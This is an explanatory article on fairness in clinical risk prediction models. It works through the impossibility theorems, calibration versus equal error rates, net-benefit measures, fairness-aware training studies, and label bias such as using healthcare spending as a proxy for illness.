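In group A, 10% of patients have the condition, and the calibrated model's average predicted risk is 20% for patients who have it and 8.9% for those who don't. In group B, 20% of patients have the condition, and the corresponding averages are 27.5% and 18.1%. When prevalence differs between two groups, a calibrated model can have the same two averages in both only if it predicts perfectly, giving every patient with the condition a risk of 100% and every patient without it a risk of 0%.

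Kleinberg and colleagues show that a score can nearly meet all three requirements only if prevalence is nearly equal across groups or prediction is nearly perfect. The result also applies to risk estimates that people make without a computer.

Equal prevalence makes it possible to meet all three requirements but does not guarantee it. Suppose a third group also had a prevalence of 10%, but the model had no useful information about its members and gave them all a score of 10%. The scores would be calibrated, but the average score among patients with the event would be 10%, half the figure for group A.

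These averages do not involve a threshold. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, dealt with the errors that occur at one, using the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who have the outcome. With FPR and FNR for the false-positive and false-negative rates, the four quantities obey

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value but different prevalence, they can't have both the same false-positive rate and the same false-negative rate. The only useful exception is a test that never flags a healthy person, since its false-positive rate is zero at any prevalence.

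In the example, the PPV is 30% in both groups. If doctors stopped treating a third of group B's high-risk patients, that group's false-negative rate would rise to 40%, the same as group A's. Its false-positive rate would fall only to 35%, which is still 2.25 times group A's because the odds of the event are 2.25 times as high in group B.

Chouldechova's result assumes equal PPV, which calibrated scores do not always have. If some of the flagged patients in group B had a correct score of 60% instead of 30%, group B's PPV would be higher than group A's. Calibration alone therefore does not rule out equal error rates at a particular threshold.

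Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, asked how equal error rates can be across groups if scores must stay calibrated. They measured false positives by the average score among people without the outcome, and false negatives by how far the average score among people with it falls below 100%. Developers can combine the two measures into a weighted sum, using whatever weights they choose. Two groups with different prevalence can sometimes match on one such sum, but they can match on two differently weighted sums only if prediction is perfect.

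If the developer can't improve the model for the group with the higher cost, matching even one cost across groups requires making the model worse for the other group. Pleiss and colleagues do this by choosing patients at random in the better-served group and replacing their scores with the group's average risk. They prove that no other calibrated way of matching the cost makes fewer errors.

In the example, the average score among patients with the event is 20% in group A and 27.5% in group B. To bring group B's average down to 20%, the algorithm would have to give all 1,000 of its patients a score of 20%, which would amount to discarding the model. The algorithm could not equalize the average scores among patients without the event, because group B's average is 18.1% and group A's can't rise above 10% while its scores remain calibrated.

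Pleiss and colleagues met the same obstacle with COMPAS. They had more success with heart disease data from 906 adults, where they weighted a missed case three times as heavily as a false alarm. The weighted error was almost equal for middle-aged and older people to begin with, so little had to change, although the two groups still had different kinds of error. When the gap in weighted error is large, they recommend collecting more data or finding better predictors for the group with more errors.

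### Equalising the decisions instead of the scores

A hospital could leave the scores alone and equalise the error rates by changing whom it treats. To raise sensitivity in group A from 60% to 90%, doctors would need to find 30 more of the 40 events among patients scoring 5%. Those patients all have the same score, so the doctors would have to treat three quarters of them, 600 people, at random.

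That would mean treating 570 people who would have stayed well in order to reach 30 who would not. Group A's net benefit would fall from about 0.044 to 0.011. Its false-positive rate would rise from 16% to 79%, well above group B's 53%, so the hospital would replace one inequality with another.

Equalising both error rates means changing treatment in both groups. The best result both groups can share comes from treating 32% of group A's low-risk patients, chosen at random, and withholding treatment from 19% of group B's high-risk patients. Both groups then have a sensitivity of 73% and a false-positive rate of 42%. Patients in both groups are worse off on average, because net benefit falls from 0.044 to 0.030 in group A and from 0.133 to 0.108 in group B.

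This is an extreme case of levelling down, which means achieving equality by making things worse for the better-off without helping anyone else. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell which found that strict equality requirements tend to level down in practice.

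*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) partly avoids the impossibility results by requiring the scores to be calibrated and only the resulting decisions to have equal error rates. It proves that both are possible at a given threshold if the two groups can share a pair of error rates under which, in each group, the average risk is at or above the threshold for the people flagged and below it for the rest.

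The shared error rates of 73% and 42% pass this check at a threshold of 15%. In group A, treated patients have an average risk of 16%, and untreated patients have an average risk of 5%. In group B, these averages are 30% and 10.6%. A developer could report the averages as the scores, which would be calibrated and give both groups the same error rates.

The check fails at a 10% threshold because group B's untreated patients have an average risk above 10%. At that threshold, calibrated scores can give equal error rates only if they lead doctors to treat everyone.

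The method works by withholding information. About 255 people in group A would receive a score of 16% instead of the original model's 5%, and about 115 in group B would receive 10.6% instead of 30%. Each score would be right on average for the people who received it. But a patient deciding whether to take a drug would want the original, more specific score, and a doctor who had it would make different decisions.

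The PPV would also differ, at 16% in group A and 30% in group B, a drawback that Reich and Vijaykumar acknowledge. They show that more informative predictors make it easier to meet both requirements. Improving the data is therefore the only approach that can narrow the gap without making decisions worse.

### Which standard should a model meet?

Since a model usually can't meet every standard, somebody has to choose among them. Calibration within groups is the best choice when a score helps a patient weigh the benefits of treatment against its harms. A 30% risk then means the same for everyone, so a doctor has no reason to interpret it differently by group. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that scores miscalibrated in one group give decision-makers such a reason. With calibrated scores, the same threshold is also best for every group, provided errors do equal harm in each.

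Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, argue that fairness concerns apply specifically to "polar" decisions, in which people generally prefer one result of the prediction to the other, as when a hospital allocates a scarce service that would help every candidate. Deciding whether to prescribe a statin is not polar, because a healthy person gains nothing from an unnecessary prescription. Group B's high false-positive rate in the example therefore does not benefit group B, and group A's low rate does not deprive anyone of something they need.

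The standard's main weakness is that a model can meet it by giving everyone in a group the group's average risk. If the developer had never collected results from the blood test that separates group A's high-risk patients from its low-risk ones, everyone in group A would score 10%. At an 11% threshold, doctors would treat nobody in group A and miss all 100 of its events, while still finding 90% of the events in group B. The model would nevertheless pass a calibration audit and comply with a rule that every patient face the same threshold.

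Comparing error rates would reveal the problem, because the false-negative rate is 100% in group A and 10% in group B. Error rates are therefore worth reporting even if nobody tries to equalise them. The remedy here is to collect the blood test, since treating more of group A at random would not identify the patients who need treatment.

The case for equal error rates is stronger when the decision is polar. Someone who is going to become seriously ill can reasonably expect the same chance of a place on a care programme as an equally ill person in another group. The fact that their group contains more low-risk people does not justify giving them a lower chance, because they are not low-risk themselves. Kleinberg and colleagues make a similar point about penalties, arguing that people who will not have the outcome have done nothing to deserve a higher score because of their group. But even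 for polar decisions, equal error rates are a poor goal if a hospital achieves them by giving places to people who need them less.

A third standard is to do as well as possible for the group that does worst, so making the model less accurate for a better-served group gains nothing. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues note that this standard doesn't conflict with the interests of the whole population if every group can have its own model and there is enough treatment for everyone, because the best policy for each group is then also the best overall.

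Which group is worst served depends on the measure the developer uses. Group A is worst served if the measure is sensitivity, and treating everyone in that group would appear to solve the problem. Group B is slightly worse served if the measure is AUROC, at 0.69 against 0.72. A small group can also look worst by chance.

In *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI*, Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2025) prefer setting a minimum acceptable performance for every group to comparing performance between groups. They point out that a gap in AUROC between 0.90 and 0.80 may have very different clinical consequences from an equal gap between 0.70 and 0.60. A minimum focuses on whether the model is good enough to use on each group of patients, which the gap does not show.

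One reasonable minimum standard is that the model should have a higher net benefit in each group than treating everybody or treating nobody. The model in the example meets this standard. In group A, both simple policies have a net benefit of zero, and the model has 0.044. In group B, treating everybody has a net benefit of 0.111, and the model has 0.133. The model therefore adds twice as much over the best simple policy in group A, where its sensitivity is lower.

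Requiring a minimum net benefit for each group still allows large inequalities above that minimum, and someone has to decide where to set it. Matos and colleagues accept that it may be a problem if one group benefits less than another, even when both benefit. They add that the group benefiting less may be the first to suffer when a model's performance declines. For ordinary treatment decisions, calibration in each group combined with a minimum net benefit looks like the most defensible choice, because both relate directly to what happens to patients. Allocating scarce services also requires a judgement about who should come first.

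### Sixty-three measures, one of them about clinical benefit

Matos and colleagues' 2026 review, *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, screened 820 records from 2014 to 2024 and found 63 fairness measures in 42 studies. Researchers had developed only 19 of these explicitly for healthcare, and only one of those 19 measured clinical utility, meaning whether using the model leads to better decisions. The review concludes that the field relies too heavily on measures that depend on a threshold and has tested too few measures clinically.

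In the 2025 preprint, Matos and colleagues sort the measures by whether developers should use them. They recommend comparing AUROC between groups, provided the developer also checks calibration. They advise caution with single-number summaries of calibration, which developers should present with a calibration plot for each group. They also advise caution with error rates, which developers should report in pairs, such as sensitivity with specificity, and only at a threshold that has a clinical basis.

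They advise against comparing overall accuracy, which treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad. They also reject comparisons of the area under the precision-recall curve, which favours groups with a higher prevalence. They reject equalised odds too, although it is one of the best-known measures in the field, mainly because it is unclear how to combine two error rates into one figure and the result is hard to interpret. They do not object to examining the two rates separately.

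The reviewers acknowledge that their advice rests on judgement and not on experiments comparing the measures. They also support comparing AUROC between groups. A small difference in AUROC is not evidence that anything has gone wrong, because in the example the groups' AUROCs differ slightly even though every score is correct.

### Comparing benefit between groups

Subgroup net benefit is the single measure of clinical utility. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues designed it because ordinary net benefit can't fairly compare groups with different prevalence. Treating nobody has an ordinary net benefit of zero in every group, even though it leaves more people ill in a group where the disease is common. The maximum ordinary net benefit equals the prevalence, so it is 0.10 in group A and 0.20 in group B.

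Subgroup net benefit adds the group's starting position:

subgroup net benefit = 1 − p + λ × ordinary net benefit

The first part, 1 − p, is the share of the group that would not have the event without treatment. The factor λ is the share of the disease's harm that treatment prevents. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues propose using the relative risk reduction found in trials, so λ is 0.25 for a drug that prevents a quarter of events. The whole expression equals 1 when the group bears no burden from the disease, and 0 when everyone has the event and nobody gets treatment.

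| Policy | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0.900 | 0.800 | 0.100 |
| Use the model with a 10% threshold | 0.911 | 0.833 | 0.078 |
| Also treat 600 of group A's low-risk patients at random | 0.903 | 0.833 | 0.069 |

Subgroup net benefit correctly shows that group B is worse off with or without the model, and that the model narrows the gap. But the gap is smallest in the bottom row, where doctors overtreat group A without helping anyone in group B. Judging by the gap alone can therefore also favour levelling down. Comparing each group's net benefit before and after the model shows whether anyone has gained.

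Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues tested the measure on 477,558 people in UK Biobank, a British health study. Their models predicted who would develop type 2 diabetes within five years. The researchers assumed that everyone with a risk above 15% would join a lifestyle programme that prevents 58% of cases. With no programme, the measure, multiplied by 10,000, was 9,801 for White people and 9,380 for Asian people. Using a model that included ethnicity raised these figures to 9,808 and 9,435, which narrowed the gap by 48 (95% interval 32 to 66).

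A model without ethnicity benefited Asian people by 32 points less because it underestimated their risk. Sending a random 5% of people to the programme narrowed the gap by 25 points but left both groups worse off than having no programme. These figures estimate what the programme could achieve by applying an assumed treatment effect to past records. They also depend on the chosen threshold and on λ, which the analysis assumed to be the same for every ethnic group. Most of the difference between the groups reflects how common diabetes is in each, and even the better model removed only about a ninth of the gap.

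The measure is most useful when a service is scarce. In a second test, Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues used a lung cancer model to decide who should have a CT scan, with a normal threshold of 1.5%. They then assumed that only 3% of people could be scanned, and tried different thresholds for the most deprived fifth of the population and for everyone else. Among the most efficient combinations, the choice of thresholds changed the result by at most 0.8 points per 10,000 for the whole population, but by 4.2 points for the most deprived fifth.

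That difference is large for this group, which gained only 5.0 points from the programme with no limit on scans. A health service could accept the small overall loss, or pay for more scans and avoid most of the conflict.

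## Do fairness-aware training methods serve patients better than calibrated models?

Developers can build a fairness goal into training instead of correcting a finished model's scores or thresholds. In the reference experiment, on 5.8 million insured Americans, these methods did not help any group more than ordinary training once treatment thresholds were adjusted for miscalibration. Some later studies report gains, but mostly over ordinary models that were badly calibrated.

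### Adding a fairness goal to training

Ordinary training looks for the model with the smallest average error on past patients. A fairness penalty adds a second term, so that the training algorithm minimises

average prediction error + λ × penalty

The penalty is zero when every group has the same error rates, and it grows as the rates move apart. The developer chooses λ, which sets how much extra prediction error is acceptable for a smaller gap. Suppose the penalty is the squared gap between two groups' false-negative rates, and the algorithm must choose between two models.

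| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction error (log loss) | 0.300 | 0.310 |
| Gap in false-negative rates | 20 points | 10 points |
| Penalty | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Total with λ = 0.1 | 0.304 | 0.311 |
| Total with λ = 1 | 0.340 | 0.320 |

The algorithm picks model 1 when λ is 0.1 and model 2 when λ is 1, and the choice switches when λ is one third. A doctor can ask whether a missed case is as bad as nine false alarms, but can't ask a patient to choose λ because its value has no clinical meaning.

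Error rates are hard to train on because they change only when a patient's score crosses the threshold. A small adjustment to the model usually changes no decisions, so the error rates can't be used to work out which adjustments would help. Developers therefore use a smooth approximation of the error rates, or they compare the groups' distributions of scores. If patients who had a heart attack have the same distribution of scores in every group, and the same is true of patients who did not have one, both error rates are equal across groups at every threshold.

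Worst-group training, which computer scientists call group distributionally robust optimisation, does not aim for equality. Its goal is the best possible result for whichever group has the highest loss:

1. Give every group the same weight.
2. Measure the model's loss in each group on a batch of patients.
3. Multiply each group's weight by exp(η × loss), then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
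4. Adjust the model to reduce the weighted loss, and go back to step 2.

The developer sets η, which controls how fast the weights change. With η = 1 and losses of 0.3 and 0.5, the weights of two groups change from 50% each to 45% and 55% after one round. If the losses stayed the same for ten rounds, the weights would be 12% and 88%.

Log loss depends partly on how common the outcome is, so a high loss does not necessarily mean that the model serves a group badly. If 4% of one group and 0.7% of another die, a model that predicts each group's death rate for all its members has a loss of about 0.17 in the first group and 0.04 in the second. Worst-group training would keep shifting weight to the group with the higher death rate, although the predictions are right on average in both groups. Developers can instead identify the worst-off group by AUROC, or by log loss after subtracting the loss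 that each group's event rate alone would produce.

### The statin experiment

Pfohl and colleagues ran the reference experiment in 2022, using insurance records of people aged 40 to 75 who had no history of cardiovascular disease and had not taken statins. The models used predictors including race, ethnicity and sex to estimate the ten-year risk of a heart attack, stroke or fatal coronary disease. That risk ranged from 8.3% in Asian patients to 13.6% in Black patients, and was 25% in people with chronic kidney disease.

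The researchers compared ordinary training on all patients with three alternatives: a separate model for each subgroup, training with a penalty on differences between groups, and worst-group training. They tested the models on a quarter of the patients at the 7.5% and 20% thresholds that defined intermediate and high risk in American guidelines.

Their measure of net benefit assumes that a statin prevents a fixed fraction r of events and is equally burdensome for everyone. It simplifies to

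net benefit = r × (E − t × N) / n

where n is the number of patients, N the number treated, E the number of treated patients who would have an event without the drug, and t the threshold. From trial evidence and the patients' average cholesterol, they put r at 27.5%. Suppose doctors use a 7.5% threshold and treat 400 of 1,000 patients, 60 of whom would have an event. The drug prevents 16.5 events, the burden of 400 prescriptions counts as 8.25 events, and the net benefit is 8.25 events per 1,000 patients.

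Pfohl and colleagues also calculated net benefit with corrected thresholds. If treatment should start at a risk of 7.5%, and patients who score 9% actually have that risk, the corrected rule is to treat from a score of 9%. This separates the harm caused by wrong probabilities, which a hospital can fix afterwards, from the harm caused by poor ranking, which it can't.

Ordinary training usually gave the highest AUROC in every subgroup, and separate models came close in the larger subgroups. Penalizing differences in log loss or AUROC, or using worst-group training, produced models that ranked patients no better in any subgroup and usually much worse. Some of the alternatives were better calibrated for certain groups, which gave them a slightly higher net benefit at the uncorrected thresholds. With corrected thresholds, no method beat ordinary training in any subgroup.

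In a second experiment, the researchers penalised differences in error rates at five strengths. The ordinary model had somewhat overestimated risk in every racial group, and the two weakest penalties (λ of 0.01 and 0.056) improved calibration while hardly changing net benefit. The two strongest (1.8 and 10) made the error rates much more equal but worsened calibration and net benefit in every group.

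Strong fairness penalties moved everyone's predicted risk closer to the average. Suppose patients with true risks of 4%, 10% and 25% get predicted risks of 9%, 11% and 13%. Doctors would treat all of them at a 7.5% threshold and none at a 20% threshold. If the same happens in every group, error rates are equal across groups, but only because every patient gets the same decision.

The scores in this example still rank the patients correctly, so a better threshold can restore most of the benefit. Pfohl and colleagues likewise found in their data that miscalibration generally reduced net benefit more than the weaker ranking did, and that correcting the thresholds recovered most of the loss. But the correction also brought back gaps in error rates at least as large as those under ordinary training, as one would expect from the impossibility results when groups differ in risk. The penalty had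 equalised error rates largely by leading doctors to treat people at the wrong level of risk.

The conclusion assumes that the records capture heart attacks and strokes equally well in every group, that doctors are free to choose the threshold, and that statins reduce risk by the same proportion in everyone. Doctors are not free to choose the threshold when a service has a fixed number of places. In 32,366 patients with a cholesterol result, cholesterol was almost unrelated to predicted risk. This supports using the same r for high-risk and low-risk patients, but it does not show that statins work equally well in people with and without kidney disease.

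The evidence is also thinner than the total of 5.8 million patients suggests, because about 82% of them started a statin, left the insurer or died before the ten years were up and before having an event, so their outcome is unknown. To compensate, Pfohl and colleagues gave extra weight to similar patients among the remaining million or so. The comparison may have favoured ordinary training a little, because they tried several network sizes and learning rates for it but only one combination for the penalised and worst-group models. That could explain some of the differences in ranking, but not why the error-rate gaps came back.

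Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) had earlier found much the same for other outcomes in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*. They predicted deaths, long stays and readmissions among 212,140 hospital patients, and deaths in two intensive-care databases. They tried training a separate model for each group, balancing samples by group, and several versions of worst-group training. With few exceptions, none of these methods performed better than ordinary training for any group.

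When groups were defined by age, worst-group training made predictions of hospital death worse, particularly for younger patients. Deaths were about six times as common in patients over 75 as in those under 30, so the older group would have had a higher log loss even with perfect calibration. The damage was smallest in the version that subtracts the loss due to the event rate, which is consistent with event rates causing the problem. But it was largest in the version that uses AUROC, so event rates can't fully explain it.

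### When the ordinary model is badly calibrated

Do, Ranganath and colleagues (2026) report a clearer success in *Mitigating Disparities in Prostate Cancer Survival Prediction Through Fairness‐Aware Machine Learning Models*. They predicted how long 418,968 American men would live after surgery to remove the prostate, comparing an ordinary neural network with a penalised one and a worst-group one. The penalty applies to differences in average predicted risk between racial groups, not differences in error rates. The worst-group method counts the whole cohort as an extra group to protect overall performance.

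The table gives the average gap between predicted and observed survival, in percentage points.

| Group | Patients | Ordinary training | Penalty | Worst-group training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 328,937 | 42.9 | 42.9 | 43.9 |
| Black | 55,275 | 51.8 | 46.8 | 29.9 |
| Hispanic | 18,648 | 38.5 | 49.0 | 34.5 |
| Asian | 7,846 | 36.3 | 43.1 | 41.3 |
| Other | 8,262 | 37.9 | 44.1 | 29.3 |

Worst-group training also improved the ranking of Black patients against everyone else. Given a Black patient and a patient from another group, the model identified who would die first 69.6% of the time, up from 67.8%. For White patients, the figure fell from 69.9% to 69.3%.

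The penalty did less well. It pushed the groups' average predicted risks together, although Black men in the data died sooner. Calibration improved by 5 points for Black patients but worsened by 6 to 11 points in the three smallest groups.

The improvement for Black patients under worst-group training is large, but all three models gave very poor probabilities. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, so lower is better. Predicting a 50% chance of being alive for every man at every date would score about 0.25. The ordinary and worst-group models both did worse, scoring 0.287 overall.

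Do and colleagues don't report recalibrating the ordinary model, which would have been the obvious first step. For the malnutrition score at the Mount Sinai hospitals, correcting the intercept and slope cut the average gap from 19 points to 1. The prostate study therefore suggests that worst-group training can improve on a badly calibrated model, which doesn't contradict the statin experiment. It is also unclear how many of the tested men were new to the model, because the results table gives the size of the whole cohort, including the 80% used for training.

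The hospital models of 2021, by contrast, left little for another method to improve. Pfohl and colleagues report that their ordinary model for predicting death in hospital had an average calibration error of 0.27 percentage points, in data where about 2% of patients died.

Poor calibration also makes it hard to interpret a trade-off reported in *Detecting and Mitigating AI Bias in Health Care* by Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An (JMIR AI, August 2026). They predicted which hospital patients with diabetes would be readmitted within 30 days. They compared a standard random forest with an adjusted one that had extra indicators for missing data and weighted racial groups to match a target population. This weighting is simpler than a penalty or worst-group training because the weights stay fixed. They then repeated the comparison with new models on synthetic Medicare claims.

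| | Diabetes, standard | Diabetes, adjusted | Claims, standard | Claims, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.648 | 0.640 | 0.798 | 0.796 |
| Brier score | 0.231 | 0.213 | 0.187 | 0.183 |
| Gap between races in share flagged | 20.6 points | 12.4 points | 69.3 points | 73.0 points |
| Lowest sensitivity ÷ highest | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.63 |

In the diabetes data, the adjusted model flagged the racial groups at more similar rates and had a better Brier score, but it ranked patients slightly less well and its sensitivity differed more between groups. The change in the sensitivity gap could easily be chance, because the 95% intervals for the two sensitivity ratios, 0.22 to 0.69 and 0.10 to 0.55, overlap heavily. In the claims data, the gap in flagging did not narrow. Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An conclude that there is a trade-off between fairness, calibration and discrimination.

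Neither diabetes model was close to calibrated. About 11% of the patients were readmitted, and predicting 11% for everybody would give a Brier score of 0.099, less than half of either model's. The models were probably miscalibrated because both forests were trained with readmissions weighted to count as much as non-readmissions, which inflates the predicted risks. Recalibration could probably have improved the Brier scores a lot without changing the ranking, so the study can't show how much worse a calibrated model would predict if it were made fairer.

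### When the model can't tell the groups apart

The statin models included race and sex as predictors, while the prostate models did not include race. This difference probably matters as much as the starting calibration. Suppose 1,000 patients have the same values for every predictor in a model, but 850 belong to a group with a true risk of 10% and 150 to a group with a true risk of 20%. A model that doesn't include group membership has to give them all the same score.

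| Training | Everyone's score | Error in the larger group | Error in the smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.5% | 1.5 points too high | 8.5 points too low |
| Groups weighted equally | 15% | 5 points too high | 5 points too low |
| All weight on the smaller group | 20% | 10 points too high | None |

In this example, weighting can only move the error from one group to the other. At a 12% treatment threshold, ordinary training leaves 150 people untreated who should get the drug, while equal weighting leads doctors to treat 850 people who should not get it. A model that uses group as an input can predict 10% for one group and 20% for the other, which avoids both errors.

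Kumar and Rose (2026) support this explanation with simulations in *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness*. They trained models on 5,000 simulated patients from two groups, without using group membership as an input. When the predictors had the same relationship to the outcome in both groups, giving the smaller group more weight or adding copies of its members only added noise. When the relationship differed, both methods improved the smaller group's AUROC.

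Fairness-aware training may therefore be useful to a hospital that can't use race at the bedside, or chooses not to. Recalibration by racial group requires each patient's race, which may not be available, as Do and colleagues note when discussing corrections to a finished model. Their own methods require it only for patients in the training data. The hospital would still have to decide how much extra error to accept in one group to reduce error in another. Unless somebody checks the result, a formula in the training algorithm sets that trade-off.

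### When the group is small

Giving a group more weight makes the model depend more on that group's data, which is a problem when there is very little of it. Kumar and Rose also predicted deaths among people in hospital with heart failure. Their Stanford training data had 13,098 hospital stays by White patients and 79 by American Indian or Alaska Native patients, about 3% of which ended in death. Making the groups equal in size by copying means repeating each of those 79 stays about 166 times, so the model learns what predicts death in that group from two or three deaths.

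Kumar and Rose tried weighting, copying and two ways of generating synthetic patients, and tested the models on 37,008 later stays. None of the methods consistently raised AUROC within racial groups, and some appeared to lower it. The models did not include race, so the methods could have helped if the groups' risks followed different patterns. They conclude that synthetic data alone can't make up for a shortage of real patients.

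The 2021 hospital study included 8,189 Black patients, about 160 of whom died. Balancing the groups during training cut the model's average calibration error for these patients from 0.65 percentage points to about 0.30. With a death rate of 2%, an error of 0.65 points is about a third of the risk, so the improvement could matter. But its 95% interval ran from 0.05 to 0.89 points, and it was one of a few favourable results among many comparisons.

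These methods seem most promising for a group that is a small share of the data but still includes many thousands of people, such as the 55,275 Black men in the prostate study. The statin study had 438,144 Black patients and used race as a predictor, so ordinary training could learn their risk without giving them extra weight. A group with only 79 hospital stays provides very little data to learn from.

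### What the chosen measure can hide

Whether a method appears to work also depends on how researchers measure fairness. Comparisons of medical imaging models have mostly used AUROC. *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking* (Dominique, Lam and colleagues, 2025) added a calibration test. The study tested the three best models from a 2020 competition to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, on 10,982 images from the competition and 603 from a New York cancer centre.

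On the competition images, the winning model's AUROC was 0.946 in women and 0.951 in men, and 0.942 in people under 50 and 0.951 in older people. These gaps were small, and differences between men and women of similar age were not statistically significant, so an audit based on AUROC would have found little wrong.

The calibration test trains additional models to predict which patients' scores are too high or too low, then checks those predictions on images held back from that training. It showed that the winning model misestimated risk in at least one subgroup, and age was the patient characteristic most closely linked to the errors. The evidence was much stronger for overestimation (test statistic 127) than for underestimation (8). One possible cause of the overestimation is that the developers added images from earlier competitions to make up for the shortage of melanomas. Like other forms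 of rebalancing, this would tend to raise the scores.

Dominique and colleagues set the test's tolerance to zero, so it could detect very small errors but did not show how large they were. Skin type did not appear to affect calibration much, but only 22 of the New York images came from people with type IV skin, and none came from people with the two darkest types. The study did not test fairness-aware training, but it shows that comparing training methods by AUROC alone could miss the errors that caused most of the harm in the statin experiment.

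Measures based on decisions can mislead too. In the diabetes study, the gap between groups in the share of patients flagged fell by 40%, while the ratio of sensitivities got worse. The gap can shrink simply because the model flags fewer people in every group. If the shares flagged in two groups fall from 40% and 20% to 20% and 10%, the gap halves, but patients in the first group are still twice as likely to be flagged. This may partly explain the diabetes result.

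Gains in sensitivity may depend on an arbitrary threshold. When Kumar and Rose trained logistic regression on data from a Boston hospital, weighting and copying raised sensitivity for some groups by up to 3 percentage points at a 50% threshold. The gain disappeared when they chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy. Neither threshold has a clinical basis. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* found that a method that targets missed cases can reduce them. Lowering the threshold can also reduce missed cases, and both approaches may add false alarms.

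None of these later studies reports net benefit at a clinically chosen threshold, which would count both kinds of error. They also don't compare fairness-aware training with an ordinary model recalibrated for each group, which is the alternative a hospital would have.

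## What happens when the recorded outcome is itself biased?

Recalibration and cost-sensitive training both measure a model's errors against the recorded outcome, treating it as the truth. If doctors miss more disease in one group than in another, the model can still underestimate that group's risk after either remedy. Statisticians use the term label bias when the recorded outcome reflects the true outcome systematically less accurately in some groups than in others.

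Suppose that 16% of patients in each of two groups have a disease, but the records capture 80% of the cases in group A and only 50% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True risk | 16% | 16% |
| Share of cases in the records | 80% | 50% |
| Risk from a model calibrated to the records | 12.8% | 8% |
| Decision at a 10% threshold | Treat | Don't treat |

This model would pass an audit against the same records, because predicted and recorded risk match in both groups. A model that correctly gave everyone a risk of 16% would fail, because it would seem to overestimate risk by a quarter in group A and by a factor of two in group B. If a statistician then recalibrated the correct model group by group, the recalibration would wrongly lower group B's predictions to 8%, and its patients would lose the treatment.

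Cost weights don't fix the problem. If the developer weights missed cases nine times as heavily as false alarms, the scores become 57% and 44%, which still fall on opposite sides of the equivalent 50% cut-off. Biased records also distort net benefit. Treating everyone in group B has a true net benefit of +67 per 1,000 patients, but the figure calculated from the records is −22, because half the people with the disease are counted as false positives.

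False-negative rates can be more reliable. If cases are missing from the records at random within a group, the recorded cases are a representative sample, and the false-negative rate measured on them is about right. But doctors are more likely to overlook mild or unusual cases, and a model trained on their diagnoses will probably overlook them too, so the measured rate would be too low.

### Why correcting each group separately can make things worse

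If groups A and B are the same size and a model has no information that separates them, it predicts the average recorded risk of 10.4% for everyone. That is below the true risk of 16%, but still high enough that doctors treat both groups. Adding group membership as a predictor, or recalibrating by group, lowers group B's predicted risk to 8%, and doctors stop treating that group.

*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes experiments that show the same pattern in medical images. Researchers relabelled 25% of one group's positive cases as negative, trained disease classifiers on the altered data, and tested them on correct labels. The more easily a classifier could tell the two groups apart, the more its accuracy fell for the mislabelled group. When it could not easily tell them apart, accuracy fell little, because the classifier had learned what the disease looks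 like from the other group.

Label bias therefore weakens the case for using race as a predictor and for multicalibration. Both make a model follow each subgroup's recorded risk more closely, which helps patients only if differences in recorded risk reflect real differences in risk. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports that introducing label bias, by relabelling a disadvantaged group's positive cases as negative, worsened fairness measures considerably more than reducing the group's share of the training data.

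### Spending as a stand-in for illness

The best-known case comes from American care-management programmes, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one of these algorithms at a large academic hospital, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The hospital automatically flagged patients for enrolment if their scores were in the top 3%, and asked primary care doctors to consider enrolling anyone above the 55th percentile.

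The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, without race, to predict each patient's medical spending for the next year. It was well calibrated for spending. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the score for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients could have more conditions at the same score because they cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of conditions. Possible reasons for the lower spending include difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and discrimination by doctors.

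Recalibrating the spending predictions by race would have made little difference, because it would have raised Black patients' predicted spending by only 3% or 4% relative to White patients', while the gap in illness was 26%.

Obermeyer and colleagues measured the effect on enrolment with a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients on either side were equally ill. The share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used illnesses that doctors recorded during the year the algorithm was meant to predict, so no real model could be expected to achieve this.

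Training new models on different outcomes is a fairer test of what a developer could do. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores from each model.

| Outcome the model predicts | Share of all spending | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Spending on emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
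| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the predicted outcome nearly doubled the share of Black patients, although none of these models used race. The algorithm's manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients, where Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. With the same predictors and training process, predicting a combined index of health and spending cut that excess by 84%, to 7,758.

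Doctors who saw the original scores corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked patients at random within each score band. If it had picked those with the highest predicted number of conditions in each band, the share would have been 26.9%.

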